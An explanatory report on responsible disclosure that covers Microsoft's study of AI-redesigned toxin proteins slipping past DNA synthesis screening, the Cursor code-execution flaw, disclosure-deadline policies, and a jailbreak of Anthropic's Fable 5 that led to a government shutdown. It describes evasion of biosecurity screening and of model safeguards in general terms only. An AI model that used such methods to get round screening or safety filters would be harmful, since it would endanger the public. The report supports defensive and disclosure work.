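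*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two checks. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known toxins and pathogens and flags close matches for review. The supplier also considers who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible.

The software works on the assumption that a dangerous protein will resemble one in the database. AI design tools weaken that assumption because they can propose a new sequence that should fold into the same shape as a known protein, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. The researchers compared this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

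Scientists use these tools to develop medicines, and anyone can download many of them. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds that the openly available tools have almost no safeguards. That makes the supplier's check especially important. In a Microsoft podcast, co-author Tessa Alexanian points out that a biological design can't hurt anyone until somebody physically makes it.

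### Testing without making a toxin

The project began in autumn 2023, when Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, were preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They generated thousands of versions of the poison ricin and asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, whether their software could detect them. The software missed almost all of them. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports a similar result but says four companies took part.

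The suppliers had agreed to the test, so the researchers did not need to deceive anyone. If they had placed real orders under a false name, they might have received the DNA for a toxin and would have found it much harder to prove their good faith.

The team then expanded the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* puts the total at roughly 76,000 AI-generated variants. The researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. They used software to predict each variant's shape, then used that prediction to judge how likely the variant was to work.

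This meant that nobody could spill or steal a toxin, but the team also couldn't say whether any of its variants was poisonous. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* that laboratory work would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it.

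In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They found that a redesigned protein could have the right predicted shape and still not work. They concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein to evade screening and still work. As with the stand-ins for illegal images, the result may not carry over to every real target. Several of the researchers had also worked on the *Science* study, so this was not a fully independent check.

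The researchers had few rules to follow when they planned the computer work. According to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), policies on dangerous biological research have focused mainly on laboratories where people handle physical material. A study done entirely on computers can avoid most of the physical risk and still produce information that someone could misuse.

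### Fixing the software before publishing

The team first had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal, a co-author whose company makes screening software, saw little point in keeping the secret from experts who could repeat the experiment within hours. But he told Microsoft there was "no reason to offer an open door" to everyone else.

The researchers also consulted the US government early. The Tech reports that a biosecurity official from the National Security Council brought a copy of the first paper to the workshop and advised Horvitz not to distribute it. Horvitz recalls sharing the paper with a few trusted contacts, including biosecurity staff at the White House science office.

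The team then borrowed a method from cybersecurity, in which a small emergency group works on a flaw before the public hears of it. Microsoft's researchers produced difficult test sequences, and the software makers used the results to improve their tools. Wittmann says the major screening systems had a fix for ricin within a week or two. A fix that recognised only one poison would have been of limited use, so the team went on to test many other proteins. The confidential work took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

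Around July 2024 the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, about the flaw and where to get the updated software. It released a preliminary paper that December with many details left out, and the *Science* paper followed ten months later. The team waited until suppliers had widely adopted the fix, rather than setting a fixed deadline for disclosure as some researchers do with software flaws.

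Before the fix, the screening tools flagged nearly all of the harmful proteins in their original form. Their detection of the AI-generated variants varied greatly, and in some cases a tool caught hardly any. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) gives the detection rate after the fix as 97%. The team's priority was catching the variants that seemed most likely to work, so the figure probably describes those rather than all 76,000.

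### What the missing 3% means

A variant that the software misses may be harmless, and the supplier may still turn the customer away, so the remaining 3% is not a criminal's chance of obtaining a working toxin. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes* that producing enough of a working toxin from an AI-generated sequence takes expertise, equipment, time and money.

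A list of the variants the software missed is more dangerous than the percentage it missed. If the misses were random, a customer who ordered two variants would avoid a flag on both less than once in a thousand attempts, and one flag can be enough to make a supplier investigate. But the misses are not random, so someone who knew which variants the software had missed would be much more likely to avoid a flag.

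Real attempts seem to be rare. James Diggans, another co-author and the head of biosecurity at Twist, told WBHM that the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. That figure doesn't include any orders that went unnoticed.

The 97% figure also applies only to the particular screening software and design tools tested, and both keep changing. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave four of the improved screening tools a harder test, using only pieces of each sequence. Two performed well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the old ones. The researchers also included harmless proteins, because software that flagged every order would catch every toxin but be useless to a supplier. One tool at first raised too many false alarms.

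Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. They think current tools mostly can't produce working proteins different enough to defeat it, but that existing screening would fail against tools that could. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* makes a similar prediction, but suggests that screening may keep the most dangerous agents out of most people's reach for many years.

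A longer-term solution would be to screen for what a protein does. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, which it describes as the easiest targets, and moving on to more complex threats. Researchers have begun to develop software for this, but Wittmann and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that none of it was ready for suppliers to use.

### Who can see the withheld data

The *Science* paper explains the flaw and reports how well the fix worked. The authors withheld material that could save an attacker effort, and divided it into three tiers. Alexanian described them in the podcast, from the least to the most sensitive:

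- the redesigned protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the software flagged
- the code that produced the sequences

The authors decided what belonged in these tiers by asking how much each item would add to what an attacker could already do. The design tools were public, so a skilled person could build a similar system without the paper, but the finished code would save that person work. The same comparison also let the authors publish details that would make little difference to an attacker.

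The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, handles requests for the rest. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want to do with the material. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and that successful applicants must sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. Likely applicants include companies that want to test their own screening software and university groups that want to reproduce the results.

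Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, says that most people affiliated with a recognised institution who have a good reason should be able to get access. People without an institution can explain why they don't have one, which makes the system more open than one that accepts only approved professions. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, and they can reply if they think it has made a mistake.

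The arrangement also has to continue after the project ends. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run it permanently, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen, which is more flexible than a fixed release date. But somebody has to keep reviewing the files, or they could stay secret long after they stop being dangerous.

#### How independent is the committee?

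IBBIS is separate from Microsoft but has ties to both the company and the paper. Microsoft's money pays for the access programme, and Alexanian, who works at IBBIS, co-wrote the paper. Because the money is an endowment, Microsoft can't threaten to withhold next year's payment if it dislikes a decision. But a critic who wants to check the paper's results must still apply to a co-author's employer.

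IBBIS could reduce this conflict by letting someone unconnected to the study hear appeals. It could also publish how many people apply, how many it rejects and why. These figures don't appear to be public yet, so it's hard to tell whether the committee is too strict or too lenient.

A researcher who finds a serious mistake in the restricted data needs to be able to tell other scientists, so the non-disclosure agreement should let them publish their conclusions and restrict only the dangerous details. The agreement can't prevent every leak, because an approved user could copy the files and IBBIS would have no way of getting them back. Each approval adds some risk even when the applicant is honest, because someone could steal the files from them.

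### The argument over withholding

The usual case for openness is that scientists should be able to check each other's work. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague to reproduce. Horvitz remembers the peer reviewers asking for sensitive details that the paper had left out. The tiers were a response to this problem, and Microsoft believes that no leading journal had formally endorsed such a system before.

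Openness also helps defenders the team doesn't know. The team worked with several major suppliers and software makers, but a small company might have the same weakness and no contacts among them. Some of the experts the team consulted argued that nobody could build defences without shared information. A company can install a fix without seeing the data behind it, but it needs test data to check whether its own software works.

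Detailed evidence can also persuade people to act. Alexanian says that researchers who had signed a set of commitments on responsible protein design found the study more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained real data. The people who gave those warnings had often left data out, probably because they feared creating an information hazard.

Other experts told the authors never to share this kind of information, because an engineered pandemic could have such severe consequences. The authors can later release anything they withhold, but they can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. A software company can often send an emergency update after a bad disclosure, but no update would help someone who had already been poisoned.

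The rarity of attacks can support arguments for or against publishing the data. If almost nobody wants to misuse it, publishing it is unlikely to lead to an attack. But one capable person could do enormous damage, and most readers of the paper would gain nothing from a list of sequences that get past screening.

The case for withholding is strongest for that list and for the finished code, which few people need and would be most useful to an attacker. It is much weaker for the existence of the flaw, because suppliers need to know to update their software and governments need to know that screening has limits. The authors made roughly the right choice about what to withhold, though they were probably too cautious at first, since they put a lot of information back between the preliminary paper and the final one.

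Other researchers have left the dangerous part out. A few years earlier, a team had used AI to design 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, among them known nerve agents and new ones that might be more toxic. It warned the public but did not openly publish the structures. Khan and Thorat describe another group that tested a common search tool, reported its false alarms and withheld the dangerous sequences the tool had missed. Withholding data takes less effort than setting up a committee and may be enough for a simple warning. It works less well when other people need the data to build a defence.

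### Wider use of the model

The authors hope that other fields will copy their system. They used it again for the July 2026 study, so researchers who want its supplementary data also have to apply to IBBIS.

Others want to apply the idea to the design tools. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (January 2026) proposes that access should depend on how risky a tool is. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this with a separate proposal for biological data. Both proposals would leave most material open. Restricting a tool could hinder science more than restricting the results of one study, because many researchers may depend on the tool for ordinary work.

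Tiered access deals only with what happens after a test. For the test itself, Khan and Thorat recommend harmless stand-ins, simulated environments, and formal legal and ethical review. They note that the field has no agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable. They cite an experiment in which a team led by Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered DNA for ricin and the 1918 influenza virus, with the FBI's knowledge. Most of the suppliers sent the DNA, and the industry consortium replied that the system had worked as intended.

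Esvelt's experiment tested how suppliers handle a real order, which Microsoft's computer test could not do, but it also gave the researchers physical DNA. Telling the FBI beforehand was an important safeguard, because the FBI would already have known about the experiment if someone had reported a suspicious order. Computer tests are safer and should come first, but they can't show whether a supplier's staff would follow up a warning.

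The biggest practical problem with Microsoft's publishing model may be that it is slow. Wittmann says the team expanded its paper within about two months, then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to publish and how. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months, and noted in the podcast that the design tools it had used were already two years old. Later teams can copy the tiers and the application process, which should save them much of the time Wittmann's team spent deciding how to publish.

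## When to publish a flaw: the Cursor case and disclosure deadlines

Microsoft's team could hold back its findings until DNA suppliers had a fix, because the suppliers were working on one. Researchers have a harder choice when a company stops answering them. On July 14, 2026, the security firm Mindgard published details of a flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor, seven months after reporting it privately. Mindgard knew of no fix at the time.

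The flaw affected Cursor on Windows. If a developer opened a project that an attacker had prepared, Cursor could run a program hidden in the project without the developer's permission. The program had the same access as the developer, so it could read source code or steal passwords. The attack didn't involve an AI model, so this was an ordinary software flaw in an AI product, and the usual disclosure process should have been able to handle it.

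### Seven months of reports

Portnoy (2026), in *Cursor 0day*, gives Mindgard's account of the dates:

- On December 15, 2025, Mindgard found the flaw and emailed Cursor's published security address. It wrote again three days later.
- On January 13, 2026, it asked on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor.
- On January 15, Cursor's security chief replied that an automated system had failed to invite Mindgard to the company's private bounty programme on HackerOne. Mindgard submitted the report again there.
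- On January 16, the report came back marked "informative" and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reopened the report after reproducing the flaw.
- On January 20, HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the details.
- Between February 16 and April 1, Mindgard asked for updates, once by writing directly to the security chief. HackerOne also contacted Cursor and had no news to pass on.
- On June 1, Mindgard told HackerOne that it intended to publish, and it did so six weeks later.

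Mindgard sells security testing, and its post ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration, so it had a commercial reason to make Cursor look bad. But Cursor accepts the main complaint. Its response, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), takes responsibility for not having answered the researcher "in a timely manner" and does not dispute any of the dates.

Independent reporting suggests that Cursor could handle such reports when it chose to. According to The Hacker News (2026), Cursor published a fix on February 13 for a related flaw that another firm had reported. Mindgard asked Cursor for an update three days later and got no reply.

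### What Mindgard published

Mindgard explained exactly how the flaw worked and demonstrated it with a harmless proof of concept that opened the Windows calculator. It advised companies to block the type of file involved, and individuals to open strangers' projects only in a disposable environment, such as a virtual machine. Portnoy called full disclosure "the nuclear option" and argued that, after months of silence, secrecy no longer served users.

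Mindgard wrote that the flaw was still present in the latest version it had tested, but when The Hacker News asked which version that was, the firm named one it had checked on April 30. It had gone 75 days without repeating a test that takes a few minutes, while Cursor kept releasing new versions. A researcher who tells the public that a product is unpatched should check again just before publishing.

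Mindgard's timeline also shows no message giving Cursor itself a publication date. The final warning went to HackerOne, which had failed for months to get an answer from Cursor. A short email to Cursor's security chief naming July 14 might have prompted a fix, or at least removed any doubt that the company knew the flaw would be published.

### Cursor's answer and the fix

Cursor replied on its public forum on July 15. It said its customers decide which projects to open, so flaws that depend on a malicious project generally fall outside its bounty programme. It also called the risk narrow, because the attack worked only on Windows and only if the hidden program had a specific name. It recommended Workspace Trust, a setting that opens unfamiliar projects with restrictions.

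The name is no obstacle, since the attacker chooses it. Because developers often open strangers' projects, it is also hard to treat the danger as the customer's own choice. Workspace Trust is a better answer, but The Hacker News pointed out that Mindgard had not tested it, so outsiders could not tell whether its restrictions took effect soon enough to stop the attack.

Cursor was not unusual in doubting that the flaw was its problem. In June the security firm Cymulate had published the same type of flaw in several AI coding tools. GitHub paid a bounty but rated the problem as minor, Google accepted the report without releasing a fix, and OpenAI closed it as not applicable. Cymulate's publication also meant that attackers could already have read about the general idea almost six weeks before Mindgard published.

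It is unclear when Cursor fixed the flaw. Rudra (2026), in *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*, quotes a spokesperson as saying around the time of publication that "we are addressing this". Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reports that Cursor had patched it shortly before Mindgard's post. In the forum thread *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer cited press reports that dated the fix to July 13. But Cursor's own statement named no safe version until August, when the company added that it had changed the behaviour and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

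If the July date is right, Cursor had fixed the flaw the day before Mindgard published it, and neither told users about the fix. Meanwhile, the customer's security team had stopped its developers from using Cursor because the team had no official statement to check the news against. Cursor replied in the same thread that the criticism was fair.

The security firm VulnCheck, not Cursor, created the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity. Three days after Mindgard's post, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment that lists a public demonstration but no known attacks. That was too soon to show that publication did no harm.

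### Two ways to disclose

The best argument for coordinated disclosure is that a patch protects people who never read security news. If a researcher publishes before the patch is out, attackers get instructions immediately, while only the most attentive users take precautions. Waiting for the patch means that most users are safe once they update, and many programs update automatically.

Supporters of full disclosure reply that secrecy protects users only until attackers find the flaw themselves. They argue that a company that ignores a report faces no penalty for the delay, and its customers can't weigh a risk they don't know about. Publication gives customers a chance to protect themselves and gives the company a reason to act.

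The two sides disagree less than their names suggest, because most supporters of coordinated disclosure also accept that a deadline is necessary. Whether to publish or wait depends on whether anyone is working on a fix, how easily others could find the flaw, and whether users can protect themselves without a patch. By July, all three factors favoured telling Cursor's users, because the company had given no sign of progress, the flaw was simple, and users could avoid it by taking care with unfamiliar projects.

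Mindgard could have warned the public first and withheld the method for another two weeks. This would probably have gained little time, because administrators need to know what to block, and that advice alone would have revealed most of the method. Publishing was justified, but Mindgard should have tested the current version and told Cursor when it would publish.

Cursor acted faster in a later case. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another flaw, which the firm Manifold Security reported to Cursor on July 20. Cursor changed the product within three days, then closed the report as "informative" and published no warning. Manifold published its findings on August 10 and said that part of the problem remained. The bad publicity in July may have made Cursor quicker, but one case can't prove it. The case does show that a company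 may have changed its product even if it closed the report, so researchers should test the product again.

### Transluce's 60-day limit

A published policy spares researchers from making these decisions in the middle of a dispute. Transluce adopted one on August 27, 2026. It generally delays publication by no more than 60 days after telling the developer of a public system about a security vulnerability. The two sides can agree on a longer period if the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the flaw, but a request for more time would not be enough on its own.

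Behavioural flaws have no fixed disclosure window. Transluce considers whether the public would benefit from knowing, whether a specific fix exists, and whether the developer, if told early, is likely to make it before publication. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, for example, waiting to publish would protect the company more than the public, because the developer may need months of research to change the behaviour, while parents could act on a warning immediately.

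OpenAI likewise handles jailbreaks and other problems with a model's behaviour outside its process for security vulnerabilities.

Transluce makes several exceptions. It may withhold information hazards, such as details that would help someone make a biological weapon, especially if the flaw is in an open-weight model that nobody can patch. It may give the developer more detail than the public, and it may remove sensitive personal information. It can also withhold some of its attack prompts from everyone, including the developer. A developer that has seen every prompt could block those exact words and appear to have solved the problem. Testing with unseen prompts shows whether the fix works more widely.

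Transluce may also refuse early notice to a company that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers, or that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. This gives companies a good reason to adopt such a policy, and protects testers who fear that a private report will lead to a legal threat before they publish. But the company's users lose the protection of an early fix, and they had no say in how it treats researchers. For a serious flaw, Transluce could ask an intermediary to pass on the report without exposing its staff.

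Finally, Transluce may have to depart from its policy if it has signed a non-disclosure agreement in return for deeper access to a model, so its 60-day promise is least certain for the models it can examine most closely.

#### The standard behind the policy

Transluce wrote the policy to fit AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish a responsible disclosure policy and follow it. Developers then know in advance what will happen to a finding, and outsiders can notice if an evaluator makes an exception for a developer it is friendly with.

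Critics doubt that the standard keeps evaluators independent enough. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the standard's checklist covers whether staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left such a job or are discussing one. One evaluator in an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there. The assessment disclosed the talks, but the checklist still correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. Such a conflict could also delay publication, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired may agree too readily that the developer needs more time. Evaluators could reduce this risk by publishing every extension they grant and the reason for it.

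### Why Anthropic is shortening its deadlines

Anthropic also uses its models to find flaws in open-source software and sometimes, with permission, in closed software, and reports them to whoever maintains the code. Its rules for this work are separate from those for people who test Anthropic's own products.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced on November 16 that the company would cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for all others. The change applies to reports sent on or after January 1, 2027. Reports already open on that date keep their old deadlines.

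The 90-day window was based on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw soon. Anthropic thinks AI has undermined both. Models can help write the fix, and if one model can find a flaw, someone running another is increasingly likely to find it too. After 60 days of secrecy, users may still be unaware of a flaw that others have already found.

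Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figures, though other cases support the claim. In September, Manifold published eight related flaws in seven AI coding agents, four of them still unpatched, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, adds that five of the eight reports came back as duplicates. Duplicates only count flaws that someone reported, so they don't show how often criminals find the same flaws. Criminals can use similar tools and have no reason to file a report.

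AI also strengthens the case against short windows. A model that helps a defender write a patch can also help an attacker turn a published description into a working attack, so publishing before most users have updated may be more dangerous than it used to be. Anthropic partly allows for this by waiting 45 days after a patch becomes available before it releases full technical details. From January it will wait 30 days.

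If maintainers don't answer the first report, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. A coordinator is a third party that puts the finder in touch with the people responsible for the software. Mindgard relied on HackerOne for this, but HackerOne was running Cursor's own bounty programme, and no independent coordinator appears in the timeline.

Anthropic keeps its existing seven-day window for flaws that attackers are already using. It will agree on longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as systems that run critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those.

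Anthropic has not always kept to the 90 days. When it announced the change, some serious flaws were past the deadline and still unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to the maintainers, but a deadline puts less pressure on anyone if the finder often lets it pass.

### OpenAI's plan for widely used software

OpenAI proposed a different approach in October 2026. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that the proposal came out of a two-month response to two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The security firm Calif had found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both.

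The plan is for critical flaws that affect many products at once, and it has five stages:

1. The maintainers and a few technical partners confirm the flaw, write a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many users get early notice, so that a hosting company, for example, can prepare its servers.
3. The group brings in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
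5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and keeps helping people install it.

The group decides which organisations to tell early by considering how many people each one protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the information secret. The maintainers make the final decision. Each recipient gets only the information its job requires, much as Microsoft divided its protein data into tiers.

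Anthropic's policy sets deadlines, while OpenAI's plan mainly sets the order in which to tell people about a flaw. OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers how long the disclosure window should be. The plan calls for revisiting the timeline if attackers start using the flaw, word of it leaks, a public patch reveals it, or work on the fix stalls. But without a date, the participants could disagree for weeks about whether work has stalled.

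The PHP response took about twice as long as Anthropic's new 30-day window for serious flaws. This suggests that software built into thousands of other products will often need an exception, though 30 days may still be enough for a small program with one maintainer. Early notice also carries a risk, because every additional organisation that knows about a flaw could leak it.

### The burden on maintainers

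Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and AI has made flaws much easier to find without giving maintainers more time to fix them. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Patch the Planet* (2026), which introduced a programme to help maintainers with flaw reports.

The backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. By May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97. According to Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, Anthropic counts a flaw as "disclosed" once it has told the maintainers, even if the public doesn't know about it. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. The share with a known patch had doubled to about 12%, but the number without one had risen from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, and others had only just received their reports.

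A maintainer can fairly object that a shorter deadline shifts the burden of easier discovery onto people who never asked anyone to look for flaws. If a 30-day deadline passes while the maintainer is taking exams or in the hospital, users face a published flaw with no patch. Incorrect reports also take time, and someone who understands the code still has to check a patch written by AI.

Anthropic tries to limit the burden on maintainers by including guidance with each report and, where possible, a patch. It also agrees on a manageable pace before sending one project many findings, and its scanning service is free for maintainers of critical projects. This help makes 30 days reasonable for a single, well-documented flaw with a tested patch, but much less so for the twentieth report to the same volunteer. Anthropic could start the 30 days for each report only when the maintainer has time for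 it, as long as the most dangerous flaws go first. Its promise to agree on a pace may have much the same effect if it keeps that promise once projects fall behind.

### One flaw under two policies

Suppose a researcher finds that a malicious web page can take over the computer of anyone using a certain open-source AI agent. The flaw is serious and has a feasible fix, and the researcher reports it to the agent's maintainers on February 1, 2027. The table shows what would happen if the researcher worked at Transluce or at Anthropic.

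| | Transluce | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainers don't reply | No set date for escalating | Aims to contact an outside coordinator on February 16 |
| No patch appears | Publishes by April 2 in most cases | Publishes on March 3 |
| A patch appears on February 20 | No separate wait for technical details | Publishes full technical details from March 22 |
| Attackers are already using the flaw on February 1 | No separate deadline, but can publish before April 2 | Publishes on February 8 |
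| The maintainers need longer | Can agree to wait if they are making a genuine effort | Can agree to wait if the software is hard to update or a standard must change |

Under Anthropic's old policy, the maintainers would have had until May 2 to release a patch. If the flaw were less serious, the new deadline would be March 18.

Mindgard was patient by the same calculation, waiting 211 days after its first email to Cursor before publishing. Counting from that email, Transluce's limit would have run out on February 13, 2026, and Anthropic's new window would have closed on January 14, the day before Cursor's security chief first replied.

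### What a good report contains

The recipient of a report may be frightened or suspicious. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) reassures maintainers that a report is "a head start" and not a breach, and acknowledges that they may not know whether to trust it. A researcher can help by giving a real name or a stable pseudonym, writing calmly and putting the most important facts first. Cleo, the hypothetical tester who found a leak, might begin: "One customer of your chatbot can read another customer's files. I confirmed this today with two accounts of my own and invented documents."

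The rest of the report should contain:

- the product, the version and the date of the latest test
- the shortest steps that reproduce the flaw, with a harmless proof of concept
- what an attacker would need beforehand, and what they could then do
- a suggested fix or a temporary workaround, if the researcher has one
- the planned publication date, what could change it, and who else knows

For a flaw in a model's behaviour, the developer also needs the exact prompts, the settings and the success rate. If the researcher has kept some prompts back to test the fix, the report should mention this.

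The part of a vulnerability report that describes what an attacker needs deserves particular care. Manifold sent Cursor a working demonstration and a screen recording, but Cursor closed the report, partly because the victim had to open a malicious project. A researcher can answer this objection in advance, for example by pointing out that developers download strangers' projects every day, or that the company has treated a similar flaw as serious before.

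The researcher should send the report through the company's published security channel. If no one confirms receipt within a few days, the researcher should try another contact and keep a record of each attempt. Mindgard's dated timeline was its best defence against the charge that it had published recklessly.

### When to tell other developers

Publishing a flaw in one AI product also gives attackers something to try on others. Transluce may therefore share a security vulnerability with other developers who are probably affected, and with the companies that host the affected system, but it does not specify when.

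If the researcher has confirmed the flaw in several products, it is fairest to tell all their developers on the same day and give them the same publication date. Otherwise the first company to release a patch may reveal the flaw while the others are still unaware of it. If the flaw is in a component that the products share, the researcher should tell the component's maintainers first, because one fix there may protect all the products.

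A researcher who only suspects that other products are affected should test them where that is lawful and safe. If testing isn't possible, a short private warning is better than nothing, but it can usually wait until the first developer has confirmed the flaw, to avoid alarming other companies over a mistake. The warning should still leave them enough time to investigate and write a fix before publication.

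One slow company should not be able to keep the others' customers uninformed indefinitely. When Manifold published the eight flaws it had found, it left users of the unpatched agents exposed but also warned them to be careful. A researcher in that position can publish the general problem and the workaround on the agreed date, and withhold details specific to the unpatched products for a short, fixed period.

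## Reporting to governments: the Fable 5 jailbreak and cryptographic weaknesses

Mindgard reported its finding to Cursor before making it public. In 2026 the US government learned of two other important findings before the public did, with very different results. In June, officials heard about a jailbreak of Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and Anthropic shut the model off the next day. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had told the government about weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps passwords, payments and messages secret.

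The jailbreak was a flaw in an AI model's safeguards. Researchers found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing AI models, but those weaknesses would exist without AI.

### How a jailbreak took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards so that the public can use it. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

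Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Their account, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own statements give the following sequence:

- On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.
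- That evening and the next morning, at least five other companies also called senior officials.
- At 1 pm on June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models.
- At 5:21 pm, Anthropic received an order that put the models under export controls. By about 10 pm it had shut them off for every user.
- On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos again.
- On June 30, it lifted the controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

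The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the software vulnerabilities that Fable identified for Amazon as minor and already known. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic later found that all eight other models it tested could do the same. Anthropic was judging its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at its request, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the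 findings.

Officials thought Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the jailbreak or paused access. The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official said the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without any earlier sign of concern.

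Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative and cited a Politico source who said the government had asked for feedback.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its models. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls before Fable's release. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Amazon's report influenced the order.

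Anthropic got its models back after training a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

### What the public learned about the cryptographic weaknesses

The first news of the cryptographic weaknesses came on December 2, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

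In a separate notice, more alarming in tone, the NSA (2026) urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They are compatible if the main danger is to secrets that must be kept for years. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to read it later.

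Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said the NCSC had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms, but he saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. His confirmation matters because outsiders can't check a finding when the method is secret.

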